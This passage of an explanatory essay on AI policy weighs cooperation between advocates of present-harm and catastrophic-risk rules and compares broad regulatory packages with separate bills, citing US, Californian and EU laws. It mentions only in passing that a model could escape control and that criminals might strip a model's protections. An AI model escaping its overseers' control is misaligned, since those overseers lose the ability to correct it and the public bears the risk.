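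Stix and Maas proposed that researchers concerned with present harms and those concerned with catastrophic risk work together on selected policies and keep their different views about everything else. One subject they suggested was protecting public debate from AI. Both groups could support research on detecting forgeries, the first because they want voters in next year's election to be able to tell a forged video from a real one, and the second because they want the public to believe an official warning about a catastrophe in 2040.

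The letter to the Senate fits this description well. Consumer Reports might want mandatory tests because companies sell products that hurt people, while the Future of Life Institute might want them because a model could escape control. They can both ask for tests without agreeing on how likely extinction is.

The weakness of such an agreement is that it doesn't settle which harms the law will cover. Both groups can support "independent audits", but legislators must decide what the auditors look for. In Illinois they chose catastrophic risk, so a campaigner against biased software who had supported audits would have gained nothing from them. Harris's broad definition of AI safety left the same kind of choice open.

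The agreement is most useful when one measure reduces both dangers, as better security does. If a company prevents the theft of its model, it hinders both terrorists who want help with a virus and criminals who would remove the model's protections against making images of child abuse.

In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (2023), Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher focused more on improving the argument than on finding joint projects. They wanted people to separate how serious a risk is from who gains politically when others talk about it. They feared that if the quarrel continued, governments might manage neither kind of risk.

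In September 2026 Congress failed to pass a law on either present AI harms or catastrophic risk, mainly because Republican leaders didn't want to regulate the industry. The dispute over which problem should come first mattered less, because consumer and safety groups were by then largely on the same side.

### Are broad packages fragile?

A serious objection to addressing both in one measure is that opponents can repeal both at once. When President Trump revoked Biden's order, he ended both the reports on training runs and the guidance on hiring. SB 53 and SB 243 are separate laws, and both are still in force.

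This comparison is biased against broad packages because Biden's was an executive order, which any later president can revoke. Trump revoked dozens of others the same day, including many that dealt with a single subject. Repealing SB 53 would take a vote in both houses of California's legislature. The EU's AI Act is also a broad package, but it is a law and has survived. Its opponents won only a delay, mainly to the rules about present harms.

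Narrow measures also fail. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which dealt almost entirely with catastrophic risk. The laws that have survived are new. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and New York's and Illinois's laws have not yet taken effect.

Still, the objection is partly right, because if a package fails, neither danger is addressed. If a bill on bioweapons and a bill on biased hiring each have an independent 50% chance of becoming law, there is a 25% chance that both fail. If they are combined into one bill that also has a 50% chance, the chance of getting neither law rises to 50%.

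| | Both become law | Only one does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate bills | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Combined bill | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Both approaches produce the same amount of law on average, but a combined bill is twice as likely as separate bills to achieve everything and twice as likely to achieve nothing. A legislator who thinks some protection is much better than none should prefer separate bills. One who fears her colleagues would pass only the bioweapons part and never return to hiring has a good reason to combine them.

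Combining bills can bring in new supporters, as when parents and AI safety researchers back the same law, but it can also bring in new opponents. Republicans objected to what they saw as left-wing ideas in Biden's order, so its reporting requirement for training runs might have had a better chance of surviving in a separate order. But the Trump administration also disliked rules that burdened AI companies.

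When separate laws cover present harms and catastrophic risk, one can also lose force without the other, and perhaps fewer people would notice. SB 53 gives way to federal law wherever the two conflict. An earlier version of Trahan's bill, which she wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte, would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, Roll Call reported. That would probably have suspended much of SB 53, but SB 243 might have survived because it covers running chatbots rather than developing models. The company with the app for teenagers would then still have needed a procedure for suicidal users, but California could not have made it publish its plan for preventing a catastrophe. None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws.
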